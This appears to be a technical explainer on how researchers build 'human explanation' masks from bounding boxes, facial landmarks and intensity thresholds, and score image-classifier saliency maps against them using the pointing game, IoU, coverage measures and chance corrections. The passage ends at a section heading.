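# Deriving human explanation regions from dataset annotations: bounding boxes, facial landmarks and intensity thresholds

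## What a human explanation region is and why it has to be inferred

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire hydrant". Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from large sets of labelled pictures, and high accuracy on new pictures does not show how a network reaches its answers. A network may label huskies correctly because it responds to the shape of the animal, or because most huskies in its training pictures stand on snow. To tell these cases apart, researchers compute a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its estimated importance to the network's output. They then compare the map with the human explanation region, which is the part of the picture a person would rely on to make the same decision.

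Image datasets rarely record a human explanation region. They record the label, often a rectangle around the object, and sometimes a few marked points such as the corners of a mouth. Researchers build the region from the available annotations and treat it as the human side of the comparison. Checking whether the region represents a human explanation requires evidence about people beyond the annotations.

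### Saliency maps

Demand for these maps grew with convolutional networks, which pass a picture through layers of small filters. Each layer produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, that show where each filter responded. In 2012 a network of this kind reached an error rate of 16.4% on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) reports this result and notes that there was still little insight into how the networks did so well. One of its methods for gaining insight was to cover parts of a picture and observe how the classifier's output changed.

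Covering patches one after another takes many runs of the network. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, obtained a map from a single backward pass. They began with a linear classifier, whose score for class $c$ on image $I$ is $f_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$. There the size of each weight is the importance of the pixel it multiplies. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives

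$$w = \left.\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

Each pixel's saliency is the absolute value of the score's derivative with respect to that pixel, or the largest such value across the three channels of a colour image. Researchers now call this method vanilla gradients. A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot, but not necessarily that the pixel produced the score.

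*Grad-CAM* (2016) works at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. The method takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map $A^k$ and averages it over the map's $Z$ positions, which gives one weight per feature map. It then adds up the feature maps with those weights and sets negative values to zero:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

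Grad-CAM computes its map on the grid of the last convolutional layer, which is much coarser than the image. The map becomes a smooth blob when enlarged to the image's size, whereas vanilla gradients tend to give scattered speckle.

### The region as a mask

To set a person's reasons beside such a map, one needs them in the same format. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Explanation Alignment*, write the region as a binary mask. For a picture $m$ pixels high and $n$ pixels wide,

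$$H \in \{0,1\}^{m \times n},$$

where $H_{ij}$ is 1 if the pixel is important to the person's decision and 0 if it is not. The saliency map $S$ holds a value between 0 and 1 for every colour channel of every pixel, because the network receives red, green and blue as separate numbers. The mask holds one value per pixel, because a person sees one colour there. The comparison then comes down to overlap: whether the most salient pixel falls inside $H$ (the pointing game), or how large the shared area is relative to the area that the thresholded map and the mask cover together (intersection over union, or IoU).

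A yes-or-no mask is convenient but discards a lot of information. It doesn't record how much each part mattered, so a dog's muzzle and the tip of its tail both get a 1. It also doesn't record what the person looked at first or when they had seen enough.

A more troublesome loss is that the mask doesn't record how people combine areas. Bang and colleagues point out that people can recognise a smile from the mouth, the eyes, the cheeks or some mixture of these. A mask over all three areas looks the same whether a person needs all of them or any one of them. If a model uses only the mouth, its map covers only part of the mask, which lowers its IoU, although a person could have decided the same way.

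A mask also doesn't show which features of the marked area matter. If every apple in a dataset is red, a model might recognise apples purely by their colour. Its saliency would still fall on the apple and overlap closely with the mask. Bang and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why some models in their experiments agree well with the regions but classify poorly. They leave the question of how people select and combine features to future studies with human subjects.

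### Where the masks come from

Their paper describes several ways to obtain $H$. The easiest is to use an existing annotation, as they do with ImageNet's bounding boxes (rectangles around the labelled object). Where no annotation marks the right area, they infer it from other information in the dataset. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, they use the two annotated corners of the mouth to define a region for judging smiles. For MNIST, a set of white handwritten digits on black, they keep the pixels brighter than a threshold. If a dataset has no such information, they propose running a segmentation or localisation model and using the object area it outputs. They also suggest having people draw the regions by hand in high-stakes fields such as medical imaging.

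Hand drawing comes last because Bang and colleagues want an average over a whole dataset, and the ImageNet validation set alone has about 50,000 pictures. Even bounding boxes are available for only some ImageNet images, so *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from partly the same group, had to restrict its ImageNet examples to pictures with boxes.

The drawback is that most of these methods never involve a person making the decision in question. ImageNet annotators drew boxes to enclose the object, without being asked how they recognised it. A region from a segmentation model is the output of another network, so the comparison is between two networks, one of which stands in for a human. A hand-drawn outline comes closer, but it is still a considered opinion about what matters. To find out what people rely on, researchers have to observe them doing the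 task, for instance by revealing a picture piece by piece, collecting clicks or tracking gaze. Regions obtained this way are measured regions, while those built from existing annotations or pixel values are annotation-derived.

### One picture, four regions

In a photograph labelled "husky" that shows a husky standing on snow, at least four different areas could be called "the important region".

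A bounding box roughly records the area an object occupies. A box around a dog standing in snow, for example, also includes the snow between its legs and in the corners of the rectangle. A careful outline would record the area more accurately.

The area that holds information about the label depends on the dataset as much as on the dog. If huskies usually appear on snow and other breeds usually do not, the snow predicts the label. Such a feature, which is predictive in the dataset but irrelevant to the task, is called a shortcut. The information is also uneven within the dog, since the face probably distinguishes a husky from a similar breed better than the belly does.

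Boggust and colleagues showed a dermatologist a melanoma classifier. On some images, the salient area extended from the lesion into the surrounding skin. These cases especially interested the dermatologist, who wondered whether the model had detected changes that doctors miss, since cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible pigment. On other images, the model relied on artifacts that appeared only in the dataset's benign pictures. These artifacts predicted the label well but had nothing to do with cancer. After seeing how many such images there were, the dermatologist said they would discard the model. Both kinds of saliency map extend beyond the lesion's outline, so overlap with that outline alone cannot distinguish a possible discovery from a defect.

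People use a third area to identify the husky. They might need only the head, take in the whole silhouette at a glance, or also rely a little on the snow. The bounding box doesn't record which of these areas they use.

Finally, the area the model uses can be any of these areas or something odder. In examples from Boggust and colleagues, a dog's face alone was salient for one correct answer and the tracks around an electric locomotive were salient for another, while a classifier wrongly answered "arctic fox" because of snow. Researchers can only estimate even this area, because the saliency map comes from an imperfect method and can highlight areas that had little effect on the decision.

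Scoring a saliency map against a bounding box compares an estimate of what the model uses with the object's location. The score is usually read as showing whether the model uses what people use. That reading holds if people recognise the object by looking at all of it and nothing else. This is a tolerable assumption for a husky, but a box around the person would be nearly useless for a smile, so Bang and colleagues looked for mouth landmarks instead.

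### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. One of the paper's examples is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then produces similar ones for a separate model's decisions. These explanations will sound right but need not reflect how that model reached its decisions. The paper warns that such an explanation may be the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge shown a prediction of reoffending would take the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning.

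They also build a deliberately absurd heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using this system would do better at their task, because a silly-looking explanation signals a wrong answer, but every heatmap is still false. By this argument, neither helping people nor looking sensible to them is evidence that an explanation is faithful.

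Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided gold labels, a rule that bears directly on boxes and landmarks. They reason that an explanation method has to account for wrong predictions as well as right ones, and that gold labels introduce people's ideas of what the model should do. In the husky example, if the classifier relies on the snow, a faithful map highlights the snow and scores close to zero against the box, while an unfaithful map that highlights the dog gets a perfect score.

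Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) make the same point in *EXSUM* about comparing salient areas with object outlines. A model may depend on a spurious correlation, and a correct explanation should then highlight it, however strange it looks. They say agreement can still measure understandability, because explanations that match people's expectations are easier to understand. But people can also come to understand a model by having their expectations corrected.

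*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) is more critical of plausibility. It describes persuasion as only one of several purposes of human explanations, alongside learning, teaching and assigning blame, and concludes that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue. This objection applies most strongly to explanation methods that designers tune to look right, and less to an auditor who compares maps with regions to catch a bad model, since the auditor is not trying to persuade anyone.

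Overlap with a box measures plausibility only if the box matches what people expect to see, which is also an assumption. The dermatologist found some maps that extended outside the lesion more intriguing than suspicious, so even for an expert, a convincing explanation did not have to stay inside the annotated outline.

Faithfulness has no gold standard that could replace the box, because nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly. Researchers instead rely on proxies, such as erasing the pixels that a map ranks highest and checking whether the decision changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open validation problem, because different proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models. This probably explains some of the appeal of boxes, which are easy to obtain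 and give a definite answer to a similar but easier question.

### How boxes became human explanations

Bounding boxes entered this literature through object localisation. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues wrote that the most sensitive pixels can be expected to correspond to the object's position in the image. They used this idea in that year's ImageNet localisation challenge, where entrants had to draw boxes around objects. They took seed pixels from the saliency map, grew them into an object with a colour-based segmentation, and drew a box around the result. Their entry had a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning method, which, unlike theirs, learned from location annotations. They needed the colour step because a saliency map might pick out only the most distinctive part of an object, which implies that even a good map could fill the box badly.

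Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. They gave each method the name of an object in the picture and counted a hit when the peak of the resulting map landed on an annotated instance of that object. The annotations were bounding boxes from PASCAL VOC and object outlines from COCO, two standard collections of everyday scenes. In their words, the test "purely compares the spatial selectiveness" of the maps, and it does not take into account whether the classifier gets the picture right. They did not present the boxes as a record of anyone's attention, although a model of human visual attention inspired their algorithm.

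Still, the two readings already conflicted in that paper. In one figure, the map for the label "father" concentrates on the child, and Zhang and colleagues treat this as a discovery about what the classifier has learned. In another, the map for "sink" peaks on the faucet and the map for "skis" on the ski poles. They list these as failures, because the paired objects often occur together and attention "falsely" goes to the wrong one. The faucet is the wrong place to locate a sink, but it may well correctly explain why a classifier answered "sink", for the same reason that the child is informative about "father".

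The meaning changed with *Shared Interest*, by Boggust and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2021 and at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in 2022. *Shared Interest* compares saliency with "human-generated ground truth annotations". It defines the ground-truth set as the features important to a human's decision, and gives the pixels inside an object's bounding box as an example. People do generate the boxes, but the definition also makes a claim about how people decide, and the paper offers no experiment to support it. The paper does acknowledge that an annotation may include extraneous information when a model succeeds with only part of the annotated area, such as a tractor's tyre.

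By 2024 the qualifier was gone. Bang and colleagues call the masks "human explanations" throughout, and refer to ImageNet's rectangles as its "bounding box explanations". They even apply the phrase, in quotation marks, to a coloured square that they had added to the corner of digit images as a shortcut. By then "human explanation" had become the name of a variable in a formula, and any mask could be its value. They also concede that defining a human explanation is inherently subjective and that several may be valid for one decision. Both points are right, and they are hard to reconcile with using a single rectangle per image.

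Object detectors are programs that locate objects as well as naming them. *G-CAME* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for explaining their detections and describes the pointing game as "a human evaluation metric". In this test, a script checks whether the brightest pixel of a map lies inside a stored box, and no human evaluates anything. G-CAME scores 98% on COCO, against 86% for D-RISE, an earlier method that masks random parts of the picture. But G-CAME also multiplies its maps by a bell-shaped window centred on the detected object, to remove whatever lies elsewhere, so some of that agreement results from the method's design. The paper also tests faithfulness separately, by removing the highlighted area and recording how far the detector's confidence drops.

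*Explaining What Machines See*, a survey by Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), blurs even that separation. It calls the pointing game "a human-centric evaluation method" and files it under fidelity, which it defines as whether an explanation reflects the features the model really used. The results it compiles suggest that agreement with a human-drawn box and fidelity do not rise together. On COCO images, the explanation method FSOD places 79% of its saliency inside the object's box, while one setting of another method, BSED, places only 21% there. Two further tests alter the image and rerun the detector. Deletion removes the most salient pixels first, and BSED does better (0.034 against 0.065, where lower is better). Insertion adds the most salient pixels first, and BSED again does better (0.642 against 0.614, where higher is better). A researcher who treated the box score as a measure of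 fidelity would choose FSOD by a wide margin, but both tests that involve the detector's behaviour favour BSED, though the insertion gap is small.

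## How agreement with a region is scored

A saliency map gives each pixel a value, while a region only marks which pixels are included, so researchers have to choose how to compare the two. They can use only the map's highest value, sum all its values, or apply a threshold and treat the pixels above it as a second region. This choice can change which of two maps scores higher.

In the formulas below, $S_{ij}$ is the single value at pixel $(i, j)$, $H$ is the set of pixels inside the region, and $|H|$ is the number of those pixels.

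### Measures without a threshold

In the pointing game, a picture counts as a hit if

$$\arg\max_{(i,j)} S_{ij} \in H,$$

and the accuracy is the number of hits divided by the number of hits and misses. Zhang and colleagues calculated this for each object category and then averaged over the categories, so a rare category counted as much as a common one. Nothing but the peak matters. A map with its brightest pixel on the dog and a broad haze over the snow gets the same result as a map that fits the dog exactly.

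Relevance mass accuracy uses the whole map. It is the share of the positive saliency that falls inside the region:

$$\text{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in H} S^{+}_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)} S^{+}_{ij}}, \qquad S^{+}_{ij} = \max(S_{ij}, 0).$$

Some papers call this measure the energy-based pointing game. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, proposed it for computer-rendered scenes of simple solids, where a network answers questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. They wanted it not to penalise a map for covering only part of an object, since a classifier may need only that part.

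Before calculating either measure, researchers have to merge the three colour channels into one value per pixel and decide what to do with negative values. Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to do this. They tried ten ways and reported the highest-scoring one for each explanation method and each measure. Papers that merge the channels differently can therefore report different scores for the same network and explanation method.

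### Measures that need a threshold

Overlap is a relation between two sets, so the map has to become a set first. Choose a threshold $\tau$ and let $T$ be the pixels with $S_{ij} \ge \tau$. Boggust and colleagues then calculate three scores:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap T|}{|H \cup T|}, \qquad \text{GTC} = \frac{|H \cap T|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{SC} = \frac{|H \cap T|}{|T|}.$$

Ground truth coverage (GTC) is the share of the region that the map covers, and saliency coverage (SC) is the share of the map that lies in the region. In machine learning these are recall and precision. IoU follows from the other two, because dividing $|H \cup T| = |H| + |T| - |H \cap T|$ by the overlap gives

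$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{SC}} + \frac{1}{\text{GTC}} - 1.$$

IoU can never exceed the smaller of the two coverages, and by itself it doesn't show which of them is low.

There is no standard threshold. For vanilla gradients, Boggust and colleagues keep the pixels more than one standard deviation above the map's mean. For LIME, a method that hides patches of a picture and fits a simple model to the changes in output, they keep the five patches that most support the prediction. In their text examples, they add words in order of importance until the model reaches 85% confidence. They describe their approach as robust to the choice of threshold.

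However, the rule limits how high the score can be. If the saliency values followed a bell curve, about 16% of the pixels would lie more than one standard deviation above the mean. Even if all of them fell inside a box covering 25% of the picture, the IoU would be only about 0.63.

Arras and colleagues also propose relevance rank accuracy, the share of the $|H|$ most salient pixels that lie inside the region. Taking the top $|H|$ pixels amounts to thresholding the map with $\tau$ set so that $T$ is the same size as the region, although they present the measure as needing no binary map. Both coverages then equal the rank accuracy $r$, and IoU equals $r/(2-r)$.

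### A face inside a box

Suppose a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has a box of 112 by 112 around a dog. The box contains 12,544 of the picture's 50,176 pixels, or 25%. Suppose also that the classifier recognises the dog by its face, and a good explanation method highlights exactly that face, a square of 40 by 40 inside the box. All 1,600 salient pixels lie in the box, so saliency coverage is 1. The union of the face and the box is the box itself, so IoU is 1,600/12,544, or 0.128.

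If 12,544 salient pixels are scattered over the picture at random, about a quarter of them, 3,136, land in the box. The union then has 12,544 + 12,544 − 3,136 = 21,952 pixels, so the expected IoU is about 0.143, which is higher than the correct explanation's score. Marking the entire picture as salient scores even higher.

| Salient pixels | Number | SC | GTC | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The face | 1,600 | 1 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
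| Random scatter, as many as in the face | 1,600 | 0.25 | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| Random scatter, as many as in the box | 12,544 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.143 |
| The whole picture | 50,176 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| The whole box | 12,544 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

IoU ranks the face far above a random scatter of the same size. Problems arise when the maps differ in size, as they do whenever researchers compare a method that gives compact maps with one that gives diffuse maps.

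The face map also scores a hit in the pointing game and has a relevance mass accuracy of 1. Its rank accuracy is only about 0.32 if all other pixels have zero saliency and the program breaks ties at random, because after the 1,600 face pixels it selects 10,944 more, most of which fall outside the box.

Relevance mass accuracy can fall sharply when faint saliency is spread over many pixels outside the region. If every face pixel has a saliency of 1 and every other pixel has 0.05, which most viewers would hardly notice, the score drops from 1 to 0.53 because there are so many other pixels. Any threshold above 0.05 would remove this background saliency completely.

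In real data too, a compact map can do better than a more complete one in the pointing game but worse when scored by IoU. Zhang and colleagues introduced Excitation Backprop along with the pointing game, and the method has a contrastive version. To explain "elephant", this version subtracts the map for "not an elephant", which usually leaves only the most distinctive part of the animal. On PASCAL VOC07, with GoogLeNet, this raised pointing accuracy from 79.3% to 85.1%. Zhang and colleagues then used both versions to draw boxes around the main object in ImageNet pictures, counting a box as wrong if its IoU with the annotated one was below 0.5. The contrastive version was wrong 57.0% of the time and the plain version 38.7%.

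### Eight patterns

A map that is too small and a map in the wrong place can get the same score, so Boggust and colleagues use several scores, along with whether the classifier was right, to sort images into eight patterns. They developed these patterns by looking through many image and text examples and refining the definitions as they went.

| Scores | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
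| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High SC, low GTC | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| High GTC, low SC | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |

A confuser often indicates a bad label. In one example, the saliency covers a vehicle labelled "moped" that the classifier predicts is a "motor scooter". An insufficient subset can occur when a picture contains several objects. In a picture labelled "shopping cart", two whippets sit in the cart, and the classifier predicts "whippet" because of the dogs' faces. In an example of a distractor, another picture is labelled "moped", but the saliency lies on a church in the background and the classifier predicts "church". Context confusion covers cases such as a trailer truck beside a field, where the saliency includes the field and the classifier predicts "harvester".

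The definitions use "high" and "low" rather than numbers, and they overlap. The dog's face has high saliency coverage and low ground truth coverage, which makes it a sufficient subset. Its low IoU also makes it sufficient context, which is supposed to indicate useful information outside the region, but the example has none. Requiring both coverages to be low in the last row would remove the overlap, because the four rows would then be the four combinations of high and low coverage.

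### Agreement by chance

A random point hits a large region more often than a small one. In a picture of $m$ by $n$ pixels, each pixel has a probability of $1/mn$ of being the chosen point, and $|H|$ of them count as hits. The probability of a hit is therefore

$$p = \frac{|H|}{mn},$$

which is the region's share of the picture. A random set of pixels has the same expected saliency coverage, and a perfectly uniform map has a relevance mass accuracy of exactly $p$. For the box in the example, all three are 0.25.

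To remove this effect, subtract the share and divide by the largest possible improvement on it:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - p}{1 - p}.$$

With this correction, chance performance scores 0 and a perfect score remains 1. A pointing accuracy of 70% becomes 0.60 if the regions cover 25% of their pictures, but only 0.25 if they cover 60%. It is best to average the scores and the shares of area covered over the dataset before applying the formula, because a few pictures with very large regions could dominate an average of corrected scores. If a region covers 90% of its picture, a hit gives 1 and a miss gives −9.

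The formula doesn't fit IoU, for which the chance level also depends on the size of the map. If a random set covers a share $s$ of the picture, its expected IoU is approximately

$$\frac{sp}{s + p - sp}.$$

This increases with $s$ until it reaches $p$ for a map that covers everything. The expected ground truth coverage of a random set is $s$, whatever the size of the region. Correcting these two scores requires knowing how large the thresholded maps are.

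### Pointing at the centre

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a fixed guess can do much better than a random one. Zhang and colleagues included a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. They also reported results for a difficult subset of pictures, in which the object's category covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. These are their percentages for GoogLeNet:

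| Method | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Vanilla gradients | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Class activation mapping | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation Backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
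| Excitation Backprop, contrastive | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards through the network to the pixels, and deconvolution maps the activity of the network's later layers back onto the image. Class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM, works only with certain network designs.

On VOC07, always choosing the centre of the picture uses no information about the network, yet its accuracy is within 3.3 points of layer-wise relevance propagation's. With CNN-S, an older network in the same experiment, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% on all pictures and 41.3% on the difficult ones, both lower than the centre's scores. Choosing the centre is less likely to succeed on COCO. If the centre's accuracy replaces $p$ in the correction, vanilla gradients achieve 32% of the possible improvement over the centre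 on VOC07, and the contrastive method achieves 51%.

Zhang and colleagues scored these 2016 results generously, extending every region by 15 pixels because CAM's maps were only 7 pixels across on their shorter side, too coarse for precise pointing. With this margin on all sides, the box in the worked example would grow to 142 by 142 pixels and cover 40% of the picture instead of 25%. A 20 by 20 pixel target would grow to more than six times its original area. Pointing accuracies are comparable only between papers that use the same margin.

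Guessing the centre of the image is a strong baseline for overlap too. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) studied networks that learn from labels alone and then have to locate the object. Their baseline was a smooth bump of saliency in the middle of every picture, made without a network.

| Dataset | Centre | CAM | Share of possible improvement |
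|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.5 | 63.5 | 23% |
| CUB (birds) | 59.7 | 68.8 | 23% |
| OpenImages | 45.8 | 59.1 | 25% |

For ImageNet and CUB, the score is the percentage of pictures in which a box around the salient area has an IoU of at least 0.5 with an annotated box. For OpenImages, which has object outlines, the score is a pixel measure described below. The last column applies the same correction as before. CAM appears to work best on birds in the raw scores, but relative to the centre it does about equally well on all three datasets.

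### Who chooses the threshold

Papers on this task often rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and cut it at a fixed value, usually 0.2. Choe and colleagues found that this made progress look larger than it was. For example, CAM's map of a duck peaks sharply on the face, while later methods spread the saliency over the body by hiding or erasing parts of the picture during training. With a fixed threshold, a more spread-out map gives a larger box, which may fit the duck better even when the map is no better at separating the duck from the background.

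They therefore let each method use whichever threshold gave it the best score on a dataset. For datasets with outlines, they avoided choosing one threshold by calculating precision and recall at many of them, over the pixels of all pictures together, and adding up

$$\text{PxAP} = \sum_l \text{Prec}(\tau_l)\,\big(\text{Rec}(\tau_l) - \text{Rec}(\tau_{l-1})\big).$$

Precision here is saliency coverage and recall is ground truth coverage, each calculated over all the pictures pooled together. In published results, localisation accuracy on birds had risen from CAM's 49.4% to 62.3%. Under the new protocol, the best of five later methods improved on CAM by an average of only 0.2 points over three datasets and three networks, and three of the five did worse than CAM. The threshold was only part of the reason for this difference, because the original papers had also tuned their methods on different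 amounts of box annotation and trained them with different settings.

If the background is better evidence for the label than part of the object is, no threshold on the saliency map can select exactly the object. Choe and colleagues prove this even for an ideal map, in which each patch's saliency is the true probability of the label given that patch. For example, many duck pictures show water, but few show the duck's feet. If water predicts "duck" better than feet do, any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water.

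Choosing the best threshold requires the annotated regions, which is a problem for anyone who wants to locate objects without them. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) report that researchers still estimated thresholds from the test set's bounding boxes. When Murtaza and colleagues chose the model using only labels and the threshold using only the image, performance fell significantly. Automatically generated boxes on the validation images restored it to a comparable level.

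The best threshold is the one at which a map agrees most with the human region. Using it for every map is a fair way to compare explanation methods, but it can also make it easier to miss a classifier that relies on the wrong features.

### Correcting for the size of the map

Recent work still faces the problem shown in the worked example. In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that first detect named concepts, such as "horn" or "tail", and then infer the label from them. To stop large maps from inflating the scores, they introduce Compact IoU, which has the same formula as saliency coverage and divides the overlap by the area of the thresholded map alone.

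Using Compact IoU instead of IoU changes the outcome of their comparison. On RIVAL-10, a dataset with outlines for individual attributes, the concept maps of an earlier model, CSS, score 17.1% on IoU and their own model's score 16.2%. On Compact IoU, their model leads 44.6% to 39.3%. They also weight every score by the model's classification accuracy, so a model can raise its agreement score by classifying better, without any change to its maps. Choe and colleagues had deliberately kept classification out of their measures.

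The formula for saliency coverage had also appeared in 2019, in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida). The paper used an extended pointing game because earlier researchers had found the original too forgiving. This version counts every pixel above a threshold as a hit or a miss, and divides the hits by the total. The paper plots this accuracy over a range of thresholds. Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper variant of Grad-CAM, led until the threshold was low enough to include 67% of the positive pixels, and the paper's own method led from there on. The plot also has a baseline of random points with an accuracy near zero at every threshold. That is hard to explain, since random points should land in ImageNet's boxes at a rate close to the share of the picture the boxes cover, which is usually substantial.

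Dividing by the map's area replaces a bias toward large maps with a bias toward small ones. A map whose only salient pixel lies inside the region gets a perfect saliency coverage score, so a method can improve its score by highlighting less. Reporting ground truth coverage or the map's area as well would reveal when this happens.

*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reports both CLEVR-XAI measures and how concentrated each map is. Its method draws one smooth outline around the area that a network needs. On 100 COCO images, using DINO, a network trained without labels, the method has a relevance mass accuracy of 0.652, against 0.485 for Gradient SHAP, which produces diffuse maps. Gradient SHAP is slightly ahead on rank accuracy, at 0.492 to 0.481. This pattern would be expected if compact maps run out of salient pixels before they fill the region.

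Their results also show why every score should be reported with the share of the picture that the region covers. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients while the picture gradually fades in from a blank one, has a mass accuracy of 0.632 on ImageNet and 0.423 on COCO with the same network. Most of this difference could come from the size of the objects. If the regions covered, say, 50% of each ImageNet picture and 25% of each COCO picture, the corrected scores would be 0.26 and 0.23.

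## Object bounding boxes as the region

The share of the picture that a region covers determines chance agreement. For a bounding box, that share depends partly on how a researcher turns the annotation into a mask. An annotation file stores a box as four numbers. COCO's files give the upper-left corner, the width and the height, as *Spatial Attention as an Interface for Image Captioning Models* (2020) describes, while other datasets give two opposite corners. The numbers refer to the original photograph, but the classifier receives a resized and often cropped version, so the box has to be resized and cropped in the same way.

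### From four numbers to a mask

A common procedure for ImageNet classifiers scales the picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels long and then cuts out the central square of 224 by 224. If the original is $w$ pixels wide and $h$ high, the scaling factor is $k = 256/\min(w,h)$, and a corner at $(x, y)$ moves to

$$x' = kx - \frac{kw - 224}{2}, \qquad y' = ky - \frac{kh - 224}{2}.$$

The researcher limits the results to the range from 0 to 224 and sets every pixel inside the rectangle to 1.

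Suppose a photograph is 500 pixels wide and 375 high, and a box from (100, 75) to (400, 300) covers 36% of it. After resizing and cropping, the box's corners are at about (10, 35) and (214, 189), and it covers 63% of the picture, because the crop removed 43% of the photograph and none of the box. Objects near the edge can instead lose some or all of their box. Here the crop removes everything within 85 pixels of the left side, so an object entirely within that strip leaves an empty mask that no saliency map can hit.

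Some researchers draw the mask first and resize it afterwards. They then need nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies the closest pixel and so keeps the edges of the box sharp. Smoother methods blend neighbouring pixels and leave fractional values along the border.

The region can also grow when the saliency map has a coarse grid. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, fills the ImageNet boxes at pixel resolution, projects them onto the grid of the network's last features, and counts every cell that overlaps a box as foreground. On a 7 by 7 grid, the box in the example touches 35 of the 49 cells, or 71%. The regions for small objects grow by a much larger factor. A square of 20 by 20 pixels that lies where four cells meet becomes a region of 64 by 64 pixels, about ten times its area.

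Pictures with several instances also require a rule for combining or selecting boxes. Karjauv takes the union of the boxes. Karimzadeh and colleagues merge several annotations into a single mask or a single box. *FAVE* (2026), a paper on efficient visual encoding, keeps only the largest box. If two dogs of 50 by 50 pixels sit in opposite corners of the picture, the union covers 10% of it and a single box around both covers all of it. If one dog is slightly larger, a map that highlights the other dog counts as a complete miss under the largest-box rule. The choice doesn't affect most ImageNet pictures, since the 50,000 validation pictures have 64,058 boxes in total, but one class has 189 boxes on its 50 pictures.

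### What the annotators drew

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how the images were collected and the boxes drawn. The organisers searched the web for each label and showed the resulting images to paid workers with a definition of the label. The workers voted on whether each image contained the object. Workers later drew the boxes in three small tasks. One worker drew a box around one instance, a second checked the box, and a third checked that every instance had a box.

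The organisers asked annotators to draw the smallest box that contains all visible parts of the object. If something hides a person's legs, the box contains only the torso. The organisers decided against asking for the object's full estimated extent because annotators would disagree about where the hidden parts were. They followed PASCAL VOC in boxing only the visible parts, though VOC also marks objects as truncated. COCO's annotators traced the outline of each object.

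*Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) attributes the split between drawing and checking boxes to cost. Drawing an accurate box takes several times as much paid work as checking one, so one drawing with a few checks is cheaper than two independent drawings. The resulting file contains one person's box and no record of how much people differ. This loses little information about an object's extent. In a test on ten categories with 200 pictures each, 99.2% of the boxes were visibly tight and 97.9% of the pictures had a box for every instance.

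Nobody asked these workers what made the object recognisable, and they didn't have to recognise it unaided because they had the label. Some categories are harder to recognise than others. In the voting stage, a good consensus on "Burmese cat" might take five people, while "cat" took far fewer. But a worker who couldn't have named the breed could still draw a perfect box around the animal once given the label.

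A recent re-annotation of ImageNet's validation set comes somewhat closer to how people see a picture. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel the images. The annotators first looked for every object, but they kept finding things a few dozen pixels across that they could identify only from context and after zooming in. They then switched to labeling what stands out on first viewing, and marked an object as "dominant" if a person notices it immediately. These labels record which objects people notice, but not which part of an object identifies it.

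The new instructions also change the shape of the regions. The original workers drew the tightest possible box around the object. Volkov and colleagues ask for a moderate margin and put five or more instances of a class into one "crowd" box. Scores against the old and new boxes would therefore differ even for pictures that have the same label in both sets.

### How much of the picture a box covers

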